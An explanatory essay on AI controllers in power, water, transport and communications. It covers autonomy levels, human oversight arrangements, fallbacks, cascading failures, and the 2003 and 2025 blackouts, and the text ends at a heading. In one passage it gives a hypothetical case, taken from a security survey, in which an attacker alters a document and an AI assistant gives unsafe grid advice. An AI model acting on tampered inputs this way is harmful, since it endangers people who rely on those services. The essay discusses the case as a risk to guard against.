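# How much autonomy to give AI controllers of power, water, transport and communications

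## Controllers, autonomy and the services that depend on infrastructure

Critical infrastructure means the systems, such as power, water, transport and communications, whose failure seriously harms safety, health or the economy. Automatic equipment has run much of it for decades, starting pumps, opening breakers and changing signals without anyone pressing a button. Companies have now begun to let AI systems issue some of these commands, and a few of those systems act without a person approving each step. How much freedom they should have depends partly on how well they perform, and partly on who loses water, power or telephone service when they perform badly, and for how long.

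### What counts as critical

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2557 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) defines critical infrastructure by the services that depend on it. The term covers any asset, facility, equipment, network or system "necessary for the provision of an essential service". A service is essential if it is crucial for vital societal functions, economic activities, public health and safety, or the environment. The directive covers eleven sectors: energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, public administration, space, and the production, processing and distribution of food.

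Member states had until 17 July 2026 to identify the "critical entities" in these sectors, meaning the companies and public bodies where an incident would cause significant disruption. In judging significance, they must consider factors including the number of users, how much other sectors depend on the service, the likely severity and duration of the harm, and whether another supply is available. An island's only waterworks may therefore count as critical when one of five supplying a large city does not, even if their pumps and software are identical.

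The United States began by listing equipment. A 2001 statute defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a briefing for US legislators, the national database grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, by which time it included petting zoos and water parks. In 2019 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) instead published a list of 55 activities. Its officials told GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, that they wanted a better way to assess how one failure might lead to others across the country's 16 infrastructure sectors. A March 2025 presidential order called for changes to US infrastructure policy, including the 2019 framework, but a year later the Congressional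 Research Service found that the policy documents the order required were still not available.

CISA's *National Critical Functions* lists two kinds of function. Some are infrastructure services, such as transmitting electricity, supplying water and providing internet routing. Others are social functions, which a society must keep performing whatever equipment it uses, such as providing medical care, settling payments and keeping the public safe. Most of the harm from an infrastructure failure reaches people through these social functions. A stopped water pump, for example, does harm mainly by leaving a hospital unable to sterilise its instruments or a fire crew with a dry hydrant.

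### A control loop

Suppose a town keeps its drinking water in a tank with a floor area of 100 square metres, and the water company wants the water about 3 metres deep. The town draws 50 cubic metres an hour, and a pump can deliver 100 cubic metres an hour.

A sensor reads the depth (measurement). A controller is whatever takes readings from a physical process and sends it commands. Here it compares the reading with the target, picks a response (decision), and switches the pump on or off (command). The depth then changes, and the controller uses the sensor's new reading for its next decision (feedback). Engineers call this cycle a control loop, and they call the hardware and software that carry it out operational technology, to distinguish them from office computing.

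The water depth changes at a rate of inflow minus outflow, divided by the tank's floor area. With the pump running, that is (100 − 50) / 100, so the water rises half a metre an hour; with the pump off, it falls at the same rate. If the controller starts the pump at 2.5 metres and stops it at 3.5, the tank fills for two hours, drains for two hours, and repeats. The main advantage of feedback is that nobody has to predict the town's demand. If people draw more water, the level falls faster and the pump starts sooner.

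Feedback is vulnerable to faulty sensors. If the sensor sticks at 3.5 metres, the controller leaves the pump off, as designed, and the tank is empty seven hours later. An operator, the person in the control room who runs or supervises the equipment, might catch the fault, but only with some other sign of the true depth, such as a second sensor or a customer's complaint.

### Four kinds of controller

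The pump rule above is fixed-rule automation. An engineer wrote it, and another engineer can work out in advance what it will do for any reading.

Optimisation software, by contrast, uses a mathematical model of the tank, a demand forecast and a list of electricity prices to find the cheapest pumping schedule that keeps the depth between 2.5 and 3.5 metres. An inaccurate model or forecast can produce a bad schedule. For example, if a pipe bursts and the forecast does not include the leak, the schedule may run the tank dry unless the software takes fresh readings and recalculates.

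A learned controller gets its behaviour from data. Developers might train a neural network on years of records, or let it practise on a simulated tank and reward it for keeping levels steady and bills low. It may pick up patterns that no engineer thought to write down, but it is less reliable in conditions unlike its training data. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) warn that a system facing a truly novel situation may fail to act, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically.

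Language-model agents are the newest kind of controller. A language model is a general-purpose system that works with text, and it becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools and let it plan and act towards a goal. Such an agent could read in the maintenance log that a crew will close a water main on Tuesday, and fill the tank on Monday night. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security risks in infrastructure, classes these agents as "frontier AI" and separates them from narrow AI by their ability to adapt in context, reason across different sources of information and use external tools. This breadth is useful, but it makes the agent's possible actions much harder to list beforehand.

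People use "AI" for all of these except fixed rules, so a claim that AI runs a waterworks means little unless it specifies which kind of AI and which part of the loop it controls. Many designs combine several kinds of controller. An AI system may choose the target depth while the old rule still runs the pump, and a separate switch may cut the power at 3.8 metres regardless of what either commands. That switch enforces an operating limit, which is a bound that people set in advance and enforce outside the controller. A limit that the AI system itself enforces protects less well, because one fault can disable both the controller and its limit.

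### Autonomy

Autonomy here means the range of actions a controller is permitted to take without a person approving each one. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the oil company ExxonMobil, rates what an AI agent can do separately from what its owner allows it to do. Ability sets only the upper limit on autonomy, so a very capable agent can be confined to giving advice, much as a new engineer who could run the plant alone still needs sign-off.

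Their scheme depends heavily on reversibility. An agent can usually undo a change to a software repository by restoring the previous version, but it cannot undo a chemical reaction that its control commands have caused. Most infrastructure is more like the chemical process. For example, an operator can close a valve again but cannot recover the water that has already flowed through it.

Autonomy also varies within a single task. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work that automation can take over into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. At the tank, one company might use a sensor to collect the readings and software to forecast the evening's demand, while an operator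 decides when to pump and walks over to turn the handle. Another company might automate the last step too and leave only the decision to a person. Both could accurately call their waterworks "partly automated", but their chances of catching a bad decision differ.

Parasuraman and colleagues held that automation changes the work left to people and can create new demands for coordination, rather than simply replacing human effort. They therefore made the effects on human performance their main test of a design; their secondary tests included the automation's reliability and the consequences of wrong actions. Their model is good for describing a design but less reliable for predicting what operators will do. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with a critique that models of this type may not describe operators' behaviour in complex systems, and that the models'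 predictions can differ from what researchers observe in real ones.

### Who acts, and who can stop it

Sharma and Pursiainen set out four ways of dividing the work between an AI system and the people responsible for it.

- **No routine human role** ("human out of the loop"). The controller acts by itself, inside safety constraints fixed beforehand and with a fallback ready. The plain pump rule already works this way, so the arrangement is much older than AI.
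- **Human supervision** ("human on the loop"). The controller acts by itself while a person watches, and that person can interrupt it, override it or take back control.
- **Human approval** ("human in the loop"). The controller proposes an action and waits until a person agrees.
- **Human setting of goals and limits** ("human in command"). People choose the objectives, the safety limits and the point at which the controller must refer a problem upwards. The controller works within those bounds.

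Supervision and approval have opposite defaults when the operator doesn't respond. If the operator has stepped away to take a call, the pump starts anyway under supervision but stays off under approval. That delay is dangerous if the tank is nearly empty.

Neither default guarantees that the person adds much. Supervision requires someone to notice a problem, understand it and act before the harm is done, and the FAA, the US aviation regulator, warned in a 2003 design standard that people cannot stay aware of a system's state by watching passively. Approval can be given without a proper check. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical grid operator who is short of time and tired of alarms, and who accepts an unsafe recommendation because it looks consistent with procedure.

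The four arrangements can coexist. Somebody chose the 3-metre target whichever arrangement governs the pump, and Sharma and Pursiainen expect a single system to run several at once or switch between them, depending on the speed of the task and the consequences of error. Other schemes divide autonomy differently. Zheng and colleagues have a middle level at which an agent may act after approval, or without it if someone can reverse the action or other measures limit the damage. This level covers both approval and some forms of supervision, so a company that reports only its "autonomy level" may not reveal whether anyone has to agree before the valve moves.

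### When the controller stops

A fallback is the way a service continues, at full or reduced capacity, when its normal controller fails or is switched off. Each of the three common kinds needs different preparation.

A safe stop puts the equipment into a state where it no longer endangers anything nearby, which for the pump means switching it off. Continued operation on a simpler controller keeps the service going with cruder control. If a float switch takes over from the learned controller, the town still has water, but the electricity bill goes up. Manual operation puts a person in charge of the equipment, either from the control room or on site. It needs staff who remember how to do it, and communications and manual controls that still work. This fallback is the most likely to decay unnoticed because, as the FAA standard warns, reducing people's active part in the work may slow their response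 in an emergency and erode their skills over the long term.

A safe stop is simple and, for many machines, right. A factory press that halts when a hand comes near has removed the hazard. Stopping infrastructure creates another hazard, the loss of the service, so a stop is safe only for as long as the people who depend on the service can manage without it. Our pump cannot overfill the tank while it is off, but the town keeps using water. When the tank empties, pressure falls in the pipes and dirty groundwater can seep in through leaks, so the water may be unfit to drink even after the pump restarts. European Union law recognises this kind of harm by defining an "incident" by its potential to disrupt an essential service significantly, whether or not any equipment breaks.

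Often that time comes from a buffer, such as stored water, battery charge, spare capacity or anything else that delays the effect of a failure. At 3 metres the tank holds 300 cubic metres, which is six hours of supply at the average rate, or three hours if demand doubles in the morning. Manual operation is a workable fallback if a technician can reach the pump in two hours. If the trip takes eight hours, the tank will empty first, so the company needs a larger tank or an automatic backup.

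In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly forces the next, with little time, slack or substitution available. The tank loosens the coupling between the pump and the town. Without it, the pump would feed the pipes directly and be tightly coupled to every tap. Sharma and Pursiainen connect tight coupling with what safety researchers call "normal accidents", in which small disturbances spread through a network of dependencies and grow into system-wide outages. Tight coupling also limits oversight, because a person can hardly intervene in a sequence that finishes before the alarm reaches the screen.

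Backups are vulnerable to shared-cause failure, in which supposedly separate systems fail together because they share a component, a design or a supplier. Suppose the main controller and the float switch are each out of action on one day in a hundred. If they fail independently, both are down on one day in 10,000. But if a tenth of the main controller's failures come from a power supply that also feeds the switch, both are down on at least one day in a thousand. That is at least ten times as often, although neither device has become less reliable. AI can extend the problem beyond a single site. Two water companies with no pipe in common may run the same model, from the same vendor, on the same cloud service, and Thapa and colleagues point out that a compromise anywhere in that chain can expose "otherwise independent organizations" together.

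## How a failure in one infrastructure reaches others

A cascade is a failure that causes further failures, within one infrastructure or across several. When a power line disconnects, its current shifts onto neighbouring lines, and if that overloads one of them, protective equipment disconnects it too. Dobson, in *Analysis of Cascading Infrastructure Failures*, describes how each failure weakens the system and makes the next one more likely. On the evening of 4 November 2006, for example, German grid operators switched off a pair of lines over the river Ems so that a cruise ship could pass. Half an hour later, 15 million Europeans had lost power, according to an account published by the American Statistical Association. People and conventional automation ran that grid, without AI.

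Most disturbances stop much sooner. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on catastrophic risk, points out that interconnection alone does not establish that a failure will spread. A dependency has to transmit the effect, and any barriers in the way have to fail to contain it.

### Four kinds of dependency

One infrastructure or social function depends on another if it needs the other in order to work. Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, sorted dependencies into four kinds. Ouyang (2014), in *Review on modeling and simulation of interdependent critical infrastructure systems*, tested several such schemes against ten examples from real disasters and found that the four-kind scheme could classify all ten.

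A physical dependency is a need for another infrastructure's material output. Water pumps need electricity, so a power cut stops them.

An infrastructure has a cyber dependency when it needs information that another infrastructure carries. When the Galaxy 4 communications satellite failed in 1998, most pagers in the United States stopped working, including those that hospitals used to call doctors.

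Infrastructures have a geographic dependency when they are in the same place. After the attack on the World Trade Center in 2001, broken water mains flooded rail tunnels and a vault full of telephone cables.

A logical dependency is any other link, often one created by people's choices, rules or prices. For example, when metro stations close, passengers crowd onto buses, even though no pipe or wire connects the two systems.

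Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues later objected that the geographic kind is really a shared-cause failure, since the telephone cables didn't depend on the water main. The distinction affects the remedy, because a second supplier helps with a physical dependency, but the cables would have had to be in a different vault to avoid this failure.

AI controllers mainly add cyber dependencies. A pump controlled by a float switch needs only electricity, whereas one that takes its schedule from a model in a distant data centre also needs the data centre and the network in between. Dependencies can also form loops. During California's power crisis in 2001, power cuts reduced natural gas production, which left less gas for generating electricity.

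### What the incident records show

Eric Luiijf and colleagues, most of them at the Dutch research organisation TNO, built a database of serious infrastructure failures from news reports. Their European data covered 1,749 failures in 29 countries. Ouyang reports that cascades involved few infrastructures and did not go through many stages, and that only two cases involved infrastructures that depended on each other. Failures caused by another infrastructure were about twice as common as failures that started a cascade, so each starting failure caused roughly two others on average.

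The database had grown to more than 4,500 events worldwide by June 2009. *Empirical findings on European critical infrastructure dependencies* (Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2010) used it and again found that fewer sectors drove cascades in Europe than many models suggest. The same group's contribution to the policy debate, *The State and the Threat of Cascading Failure across Critical Infrastructures* (van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2011), found that cascades were not rare, but that they followed a few one-way paths around energy and telecommunications and mostly stopped quickly.

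Failures that spread between infrastructures started mainly in energy and telecommunications. In a survey of Japan's Tokai region that Ouyang cites, manufacturers expected output to fall almost to zero if they lost only electricity. Power cuts in the disasters Ouyang reviewed also stopped traffic signals, water pumps and cash machines. In three months of incident reports after the World Trade Center attack, transport and power had most of their dependency problems in the first week, while banking, government and emergency services had more and more as restoration went on.

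News reports are a biased sample of failures. Journalists rarely hear of a dependency failure that engineers contain inside a substation, so the database probably misses many short cascades. But they also ignore most small, isolated breakdowns, which makes cascades look like a larger share of all failures than they are. Ouyang lists three possible explanations for the shallow cascades: companies manage their dependencies well, the dependencies are weak, or the failures happen at a technical level that reporters cannot see. The data cannot show which of these apply. They also end in 2009, long before outages at Rogers and Amazon showed how much now depends on a single company's network.

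Van Eeten and colleagues concluded that their findings undermine the case for more intrusive public oversight. Incident counts are limited evidence for that conclusion, because one deep cascade can do more harm than hundreds of shallow ones. The records are better evidence for examining controllers in power and telecommunications first.

### Why coupled networks can collapse suddenly

The best-known theoretical argument for worrying about deep cascades comes from *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* by Buldyrev, Parshani, Paul and colleagues (2009, published in *Nature* in 2010). *A Survey of Interdependency Models for Critical Infrastructure Networks* (2017) traces their motivation to the 2003 Italian blackout. Their model has two networks, such as power and communications, and each node in one depends on a partner in the other. A node works only while its partner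 works and it remains connected to the main surviving part of its own network.

In a simple example, six towns each have an electrical substation and a telephone exchange. Each exchange needs its town's substation for electricity, and each substation needs its town's exchange to receive commands. Power lines connect town 1 to 5, 2 to 3, 2 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 6. Telephone cables connect town 1 to 2, 1 to 3, 3 to 4, 3 to 5 and 5 to 6. The first failure occurs when substation 1 burns down.

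| Step | What stops working | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Substation 1 | Fire; the other five substations are still connected |
| 2 | Exchanges 1 and 2 | Exchange 1 has no electricity, and exchange 2 reached the others only through it |
| 3 | Substations 2 and 3 | Substation 2 receives no commands, and substation 3 reached the others only through it |
| 4 | Exchanges 3 and 4 | Exchange 3 has no electricity, and exchange 4 reached the others only through it |
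| 5 | Substation 4 | It receives no commands |

Towns 5 and 6 survive because their substations and exchanges are still connected to each other. The power grid lost four substations because of the fire, but would have lost only one if it had not depended on the telephones.

The difference is sharper in large networks. If each node in a single random network has *k* links on average, and *x* is the share of nodes in the main connected part, a node has no link to that part with probability e^(−*kx*), so *x* = 1 − e^(−*kx*). As links disappear, *x* shrinks smoothly and reaches zero at *k* = 1. In two coupled networks a node must be connected in both, which squares the right-hand side: *x* = (1 − e^(−*kx*))². This equation has no solution above zero when *k* is below about 2.45, the threshold that Buldyrev and colleagues found. At 2.5 links per node, 62% of the nodes still work. At 2.4 none do,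 although a single network would keep 88% of its nodes connected. An engineer watching the coupled networks lose links one by one would get little warning before they collapsed.

They also found that coupled networks are more likely to collapse when their nodes differ more widely in how many connections they have. A single network with a few highly connected hubs and many minor nodes withstands random failures well, since most failures hit minor nodes. When networks are coupled, however, a hub may depend on a minor node in the other network and fail with it.

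### The reply from power-flow physics

When a power line fails, its current moves onto the lines that remain, which is not how this model assumes electricity spreads. In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, Korkali, Veneman, Tivnan and colleagues (2017) compared a model of Buldyrev's type with three models that followed the physics of power flow in a grid coupled to a communications network. The simple model was safest with no coupling, but in the grid models more coupling made the grid less vulnerable in every case except an extreme one, in which a communications failure immediately caused a grid failure.

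Coupling can help because a control room that sees an overloaded line can reduce demand or move generation before the line trips. The network model includes the ways a communications link can fail but leaves out what the link does while it works. However, when Korkali and colleagues compared the physics of a grid by itself with a simple model of contagion, the grid was more vulnerable.

So the disagreement is largely about what equipment does when it loses contact. Suppose the map of the six towns stays the same, but a substation that receives no commands keeps its last settings. Then step 3 never happens, and five of the six towns keep their electricity, although nobody can adjust substation 2 remotely. If the exchanges also have batteries, step 2 happens some hours later.

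Most substations keep delivering power when they lose contact with a control room, which puts real grids closer to Korkali's models. The scarcity of mutual cases in Luiijf's data fits with this. However, holding the last setting works only temporarily. Ouyang's disaster cases include power and water systems that partly failed because lost communications left operators unable to see or control them. A company could also create the extreme case by accident. Suppose a remote AI system sends a battery plant new commands every few seconds, and the plant shuts down when they stop. Any network fault that interrupts the commands would then also cut off the plant's power supply to the grid.

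### Buffers set the order of failure

A map of dependencies shows what can fail, but the order and timing of failures depend on buffers. Each thing a service needs runs out at the time its supply stops plus the hours its buffer lasts. The service fails when the first of them runs out.

Suppose the power goes out at noon in the town with the 100-square-metre water tank. The traffic signals have no batteries and fail at once. The mobile phone masts have four hours of battery and fail at 4 p.m. The water in the tank is 3 metres deep, enough for six hours, so the taps run dry at 6 p.m. The hospital has enough diesel to generate electricity for 24 hours, but its own water tank lasts only two hours after the mains water fails, so it runs out of water at 8 p.m., sixteen hours before it runs out of electricity.

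If the power returns at 5 p.m., the town has lost only its signals and phones. An observer would record a shallow cascade and might conclude that the water supply does not depend much on power. This is one reason to be careful with the European data, since some of those cascades may have stopped because a repair crew arrived before a tank emptied.

Using the buffers also creates new dependencies. Once the hospital is running on its generator, it starts to need diesel deliveries. These require a lorry, a driver and a clear road, and the hospital has to place the order before the phones fail at 4 p.m.

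A controller can change this timetable without breaking any rule. It is allowed to keep the tank level anywhere between 2.5 and 3.5 metres, which is five to seven hours of supply. Software that minimises the electricity bill will tend to let the level fall during the evening, when power is expensive, and refill the tank at night. If the power fails at the end of the evening, the town then has five hours of water, which leaves it up to two hours less to find a generator.

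### Blackout sizes and the loss of slack

Large blackouts are far less common than small ones, but more common than people might expect. Ouyang cites an estimate that blackouts affecting at least a million people occurred in the United States about every four months. Dobson, Carreras, Lynch and colleagues (2007), in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts*, reported that data from several countries suggest a power law, a pattern in which each tenfold increase in size reduces frequency by the same factor. If blackouts ten times as large are a tenth as frequent, for example, the large ones leave as many people without power over the decades as the small ones do. A company that judges its risk by typical blackouts would therefore overlook much of that risk.

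If each power line failure causes λ further failures on average, a cascade that starts with one failure averages 1 + λ + λ² + … failures in total, which equals 1/(1 − λ) when λ is below 1. The average is two failures at λ = 0.5, ten at 0.9 and a hundred at 0.99. Heavier loading raises λ, because a line that is nearly full can carry little of the current diverted from a failed neighbour. Near the critical point, λ = 1, cascades of every size occur and their sizes follow a power law.

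Dobson, Carreras and colleagues proposed that grids move close to the critical point gradually. As demand grows, economic pressure encourages companies to use their existing lines more fully, which shrinks the safety margins. After a blackout, engineers strengthen the parts that failed, and the margins recover until growth uses them up again. In the group's simulated grid, these opposing pressures brought the system close to the critical point. An improvement in reliability may therefore not last, because it allows the company to carry more load. The group also warned that some ways of suppressing small blackouts could eventually raise the risk of large ones.

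The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the pattern. Large blackouts are rare, so their frequency is hard to estimate. A power law can also have other causes, such as the enormous variation in the size of storms, which cause many blackouts. The simulation shows that the proposed mechanism can work, but not that it explains any particular country's blackout record.

AI controllers that optimise for efficiency could contribute to the same process. Suppose operators have kept a line at or below 80 megawatts, and an AI system with better forecasts can run it at 90 with no more risk. The company can keep the extra 10 megawatts as a margin or sell them. If it sells them, the risk is no lower than before, and the service comes to rely on the AI system. A fallback to manual control that was adequate when the AI was installed can then become inadequate, even if nobody changes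 it. When the AI system fails on a busy afternoon, the operators have to manage a line carrying more than they have ever handled, and may have to cut off customers to bring it back to 80.

This inference has several gaps. In the theory, margin shrinks over years through investment and regulation, while a controller works over seconds or hours, within limits that somebody else sets. Its developers can include spare capacity among its objectives or forbid it to go below a fixed reserve. The research group did not model AI, and a controller that spots overloads early might lower λ by more than the extra load raises it. Grid companies have also used cost-minimising software for decades, so AI would strengthen an existing pressure. The theory does justify checking how much margin remains after a controller has run for a year or two, in addition to counting the faults it has prevented.

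### Deaths in New York in August 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 cut power across the north-eastern United States and part of Canada, for up to four days in some places. AI did not run the grid, but the measured harm is still relevant to AI because a person on an electric breathing machine loses power whichever controller caused the cut.

*Lights Out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) estimated how many people the blackout killed in New York City. The study used the city's daily deaths from 1987 to 2005 to estimate how many people would have died on those two August days without the blackout, given the weather, the season and the long-term trend. Counting death certificates that mention the blackout would have missed most of the effect, since a heart attack on a dark staircase is recorded like any other heart attack. Accidental deaths were 122% above the expected number and deaths from disease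 were 25% above it, for a total of about 90 additional deaths.

The estimate for accidents is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 28% to 287%. The interval for disease is narrower, from 12% to 41%, and supports the more important finding that a blackout of little more than a day kills people who are already ill. The study covers one city in one hot week, so the figure would not apply directly to a winter blackout or to a town with few high-rise buildings. It also cannot show how many deaths resulted from the failure of each service, such as lifts, air conditioning, transport and home medical equipment. Even so, anyone deciding how much autonomy to give a grid controller has reason to count a city-wide power cut as a threat to life as well as an economic loss.

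### Cascades through shared AI models, data and software

Recent research suggests that AI could give failures another route between infrastructures. Thapa and colleagues define a cross-system cascade as a local AI failure, compromise or bad decision that spreads into other infrastructure. They argue that shared models, shared data and synchronised automation can create paths between systems that no pipe or cable connects. For example, water companies with separate pipe networks could receive the same faulty update on the same night if they use the same model.

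Shared conventional software has already spread failures between organisations. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and emergency call centres in several countries. In *Analyzing the Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructures*, Klaver and Luiijf describe an earlier vulnerability in Citrix software that exposed many organisations at the same time. The shared component was not an AI controller in either case, but both are evidence that common software can put otherwise separate organisations at risk together. An AI model is also software that many organisations may share.

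Accounts of AI failures spreading between infrastructures remain conjecture. In Thapa and colleagues' hypothetical case of the hurried grid operator, an attacker alters a document and the AI assistant gives unsafe advice based on it. Following that advice changes protection settings and puts more stress on neighbouring systems. Other automated tools then reuse the same false information, which slows the recovery. Each step is plausible, but the example doesn't show how often they would all occur together. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that an AI failure could travel far beyond its origin because electricity and information technology act as hubs. The incident records support the claim about hubs but contain no information about AI failures.

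Shared models could also cause trouble when nothing is broken. If 2,000 waterworks use the same scheduling model, and it starts a 500-kilowatt pump at each of them when the cheap tariff begins, the grid has to supply another 1,000 megawatts at once, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Each decision would be sensible for the individual waterworks. Ordinary timers can cause the same surge, and a randomised delay is an inexpensive remedy. Britain's Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021 require car chargers to have one so that they do not all switch on together.

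A shared model can cause failures in many places only if each site has the same fault, something triggers it at about the same time, and the local operating limits don't block the bad command. Companies can make all three less likely by installing updates at a few sites first, using different suppliers for the main controller and its backup, and keeping the limits in equipment that does not run the shared model. Regulators could also find out how common the problem is by requiring companies to name the model, version and supplier in incident reports. Without those details, regulators would count simultaneous failures with one cause as separate accidents.

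## The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, the electricity grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's electricity transmission companies, convened a panel that grew to 49 experts from grid companies and regulators. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) traces the collapse to several weaknesses in how Spain controlled voltage.

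No AI controlled this grid. Operators switched some equipment by hand, and conventional automatic devices did the rest. We therefore cannot tell from the blackout whether an AI system would have done better, but it shows what can happen when a task that must be finished within seconds waits for a person.

### Voltage and reactive power

Voltage is the electrical pressure that pushes current through a wire. Europe's main transmission lines run at about 400 kilovolts (kV), with a normal range of 380 to 420 kV. Excessive voltage can destroy insulation, so power stations and substations have protection devices that automatically disconnect equipment when the voltage exceeds a set limit.

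Current in the grid alternates direction, completing 50 cycles a second. In every cycle, motors, transformers and power lines store a little energy and release it. Engineers call this back-and-forth flow reactive power. It does no useful work, but a surplus raises the local voltage and a shortage lowers it.

A long power line produces reactive power at a fairly constant rate and absorbs it in proportion to the square of the current. Suppose a line produces 60 units and absorbs 100 at full load, a shortage of 40. At half load it absorbs only 25, which leaves a surplus of 35. A surplus raises the voltage, so high voltage is mainly a problem of lightly loaded grids. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, points out that sunny days produce these conditions, because local solar panels meet much of the demand and the transmission lines carry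 less.

Grid companies have two main ways to remove the surplus reactive power. A shunt reactor is a large coil that absorbs a roughly fixed amount whenever it is connected. A large conventional generator can adjust how much it absorbs as the voltage changes.

Most Spanish wind and solar plants could not help in this second way, because the rules had them absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. If a solar farm producing 100 megawatts (MW) absorbs 20 units, it absorbs only 10 after cutting its output to 50 MW. The cut also reduces the load on the lines, which adds to the surplus of reactive power. The plants were technically able to respond to voltage instead. Red Eléctrica, the company that runs Spain's transmission grid, had identified the gap and was waiting for regulators to approve a change, according to UKERC.

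### The half-hour before the collapse

Twice that lunchtime, power swung back and forth between parts of the grid. The first episode lasted from 12:03 to 12:08 and mainly affected Spain and Portugal. The second, from 12:19 to 12:22, was a slower swing across continental Europe. Such oscillations can grow until they break a grid apart, so operators in Spain and France followed an agreed procedure to damp them. They reduced Spain's exports to France and reconnected lines within Spain. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) puts the number of reconnected lines at 11.

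The procedure damped the swings, but it also raised the voltage because it left more lines in service with less power flowing through them. Operators had also disconnected shunt reactors to raise the voltage when it dipped during the swings, so the grid came out of the second episode with less equipment connected to absorb surplus reactive power.

Operators carried out more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage over the morning, according to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026). In one ten-minute period they disconnected 17 reactors, connected five lines and twice changed the voltage setting of a cable link. EPRI is an American research institute. Iberdrola and Endesa, two Spanish electricity companies that own power stations, paid for the review and had an interest in drawing attention to the control room, although the count is adapted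 from the ENTSO-E panel's data.

Control rooms usually have software that checks whether the next fault would be dangerous. It typically runs every five to fifteen minutes, so its latest results are out of date after several quick switching actions. EPRI could not tell from the published investigations which software of this kind the Spanish operators had, or whether it gave any warning.

### Ninety seconds

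At 12:32 the oscillations had died down and the voltage was below 420 kV. Large wind and solar plants then cut their output by about 500 MW and absorbed less reactive power as a result. Smaller plants also reduced their output or disconnected, and some rooftop solar systems switched off because of high voltage. The voltage rose for almost a minute before the first large disconnection.

All but the last two times in the table come from the ENTSO-E panel. The time for the cable link comes from ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a presentation of the panel's earlier findings, and the time of the final collapse comes from the Government of Spain's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee for the analysis* (2025).

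| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces start to disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are disconnected |
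| 12:33:24 | The direct-current cable link to France stops carrying power |
| 12:33:30 | The voltage is zero across mainland Spain and Portugal |

The plants that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so losing them raised the voltage further, which caused more plants to disconnect. Until 12:33:18 all the losses were in Spain.

Losing so much generation also slowed the generators that remained. All the large conventional generators on the continental grid normally turn in step, or in synchronism. When those in Spain and Portugal slowed, they fell out of step with the rest, and protection devices cut the lines to France. This kept the blackout from spreading to the rest of Europe, apart from a brief disturbance in south-west France, but the peninsula could no longer draw power from its neighbours.

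Spain's voltage was more than 10% above its nominal value for 16 seconds, according to the classification chapter of ENTSO-E's final report. European rules for classifying incidents count high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, so the high voltage that brought down the Spanish and Portuguese grids did not qualify.

### Why switching by hand was too slow

At 12:32, operators had connected about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity. The rest could have absorbed more reactive power, but the ENTSO-E panel found that manual switching was too slow to connect it in time. An operator has to notice the voltage rise, choose a reactor, check that connecting it is safe and send the command. Operators had 57 seconds between the start of the rise and the first large disconnection, and about 20 more before the third.

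This is strong evidence against requiring human approval for that task. An AI system that instantly recommended the right reactors but then waited for an operator to agree would have caused much the same delay. An automatic switch supervised by a human would have avoided the delay, although the supervisor could have done little to correct the switch during those 77 seconds.

It is less certain that automatic switching would have prevented the blackout. The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have stopped the cascade, which suggests that the idle reactors mattered. But a reactor works best close to the problem, and it absorbs reactive power in a fixed block rather than adjusting continuously. Red Eléctrica (2025) argued that its reactors had worked correctly and could not make up for generators that failed to regulate voltage as the rules required.

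Other countries do use automatic switching. EPRI reports that France has it on about half of its comparable equipment. In Sweden in 2022, during a seven-second fault near a transformer, 35 devices switched automatically in quick succession, which helped prevent a collapse. The voltage in that event went both too low and too high. An automatic controller in Spain might also have disconnected reactors when the voltage dipped during the oscillations, as the operators did, but it could have reconnected them within seconds. Its designers would have had to keep it from switching back and forth with every swing.

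People had much more time for some other decisions. On the evening of 27 April, a power station in Andalusia became unavailable. According to ESIG, Red Eléctrica replaced it overnight but decided the next morning, after a security assessment, that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. EPRI found that the number of generators scheduled to control voltage that day was the lowest of 2025 up to then. Choosing which power stations to run takes hours, so a person can review the choice properly whether software or a colleague proposes it. The case for removing human approval applies to switching the reactors but not to this kind of planning.

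### Automatic devices that spread the failure

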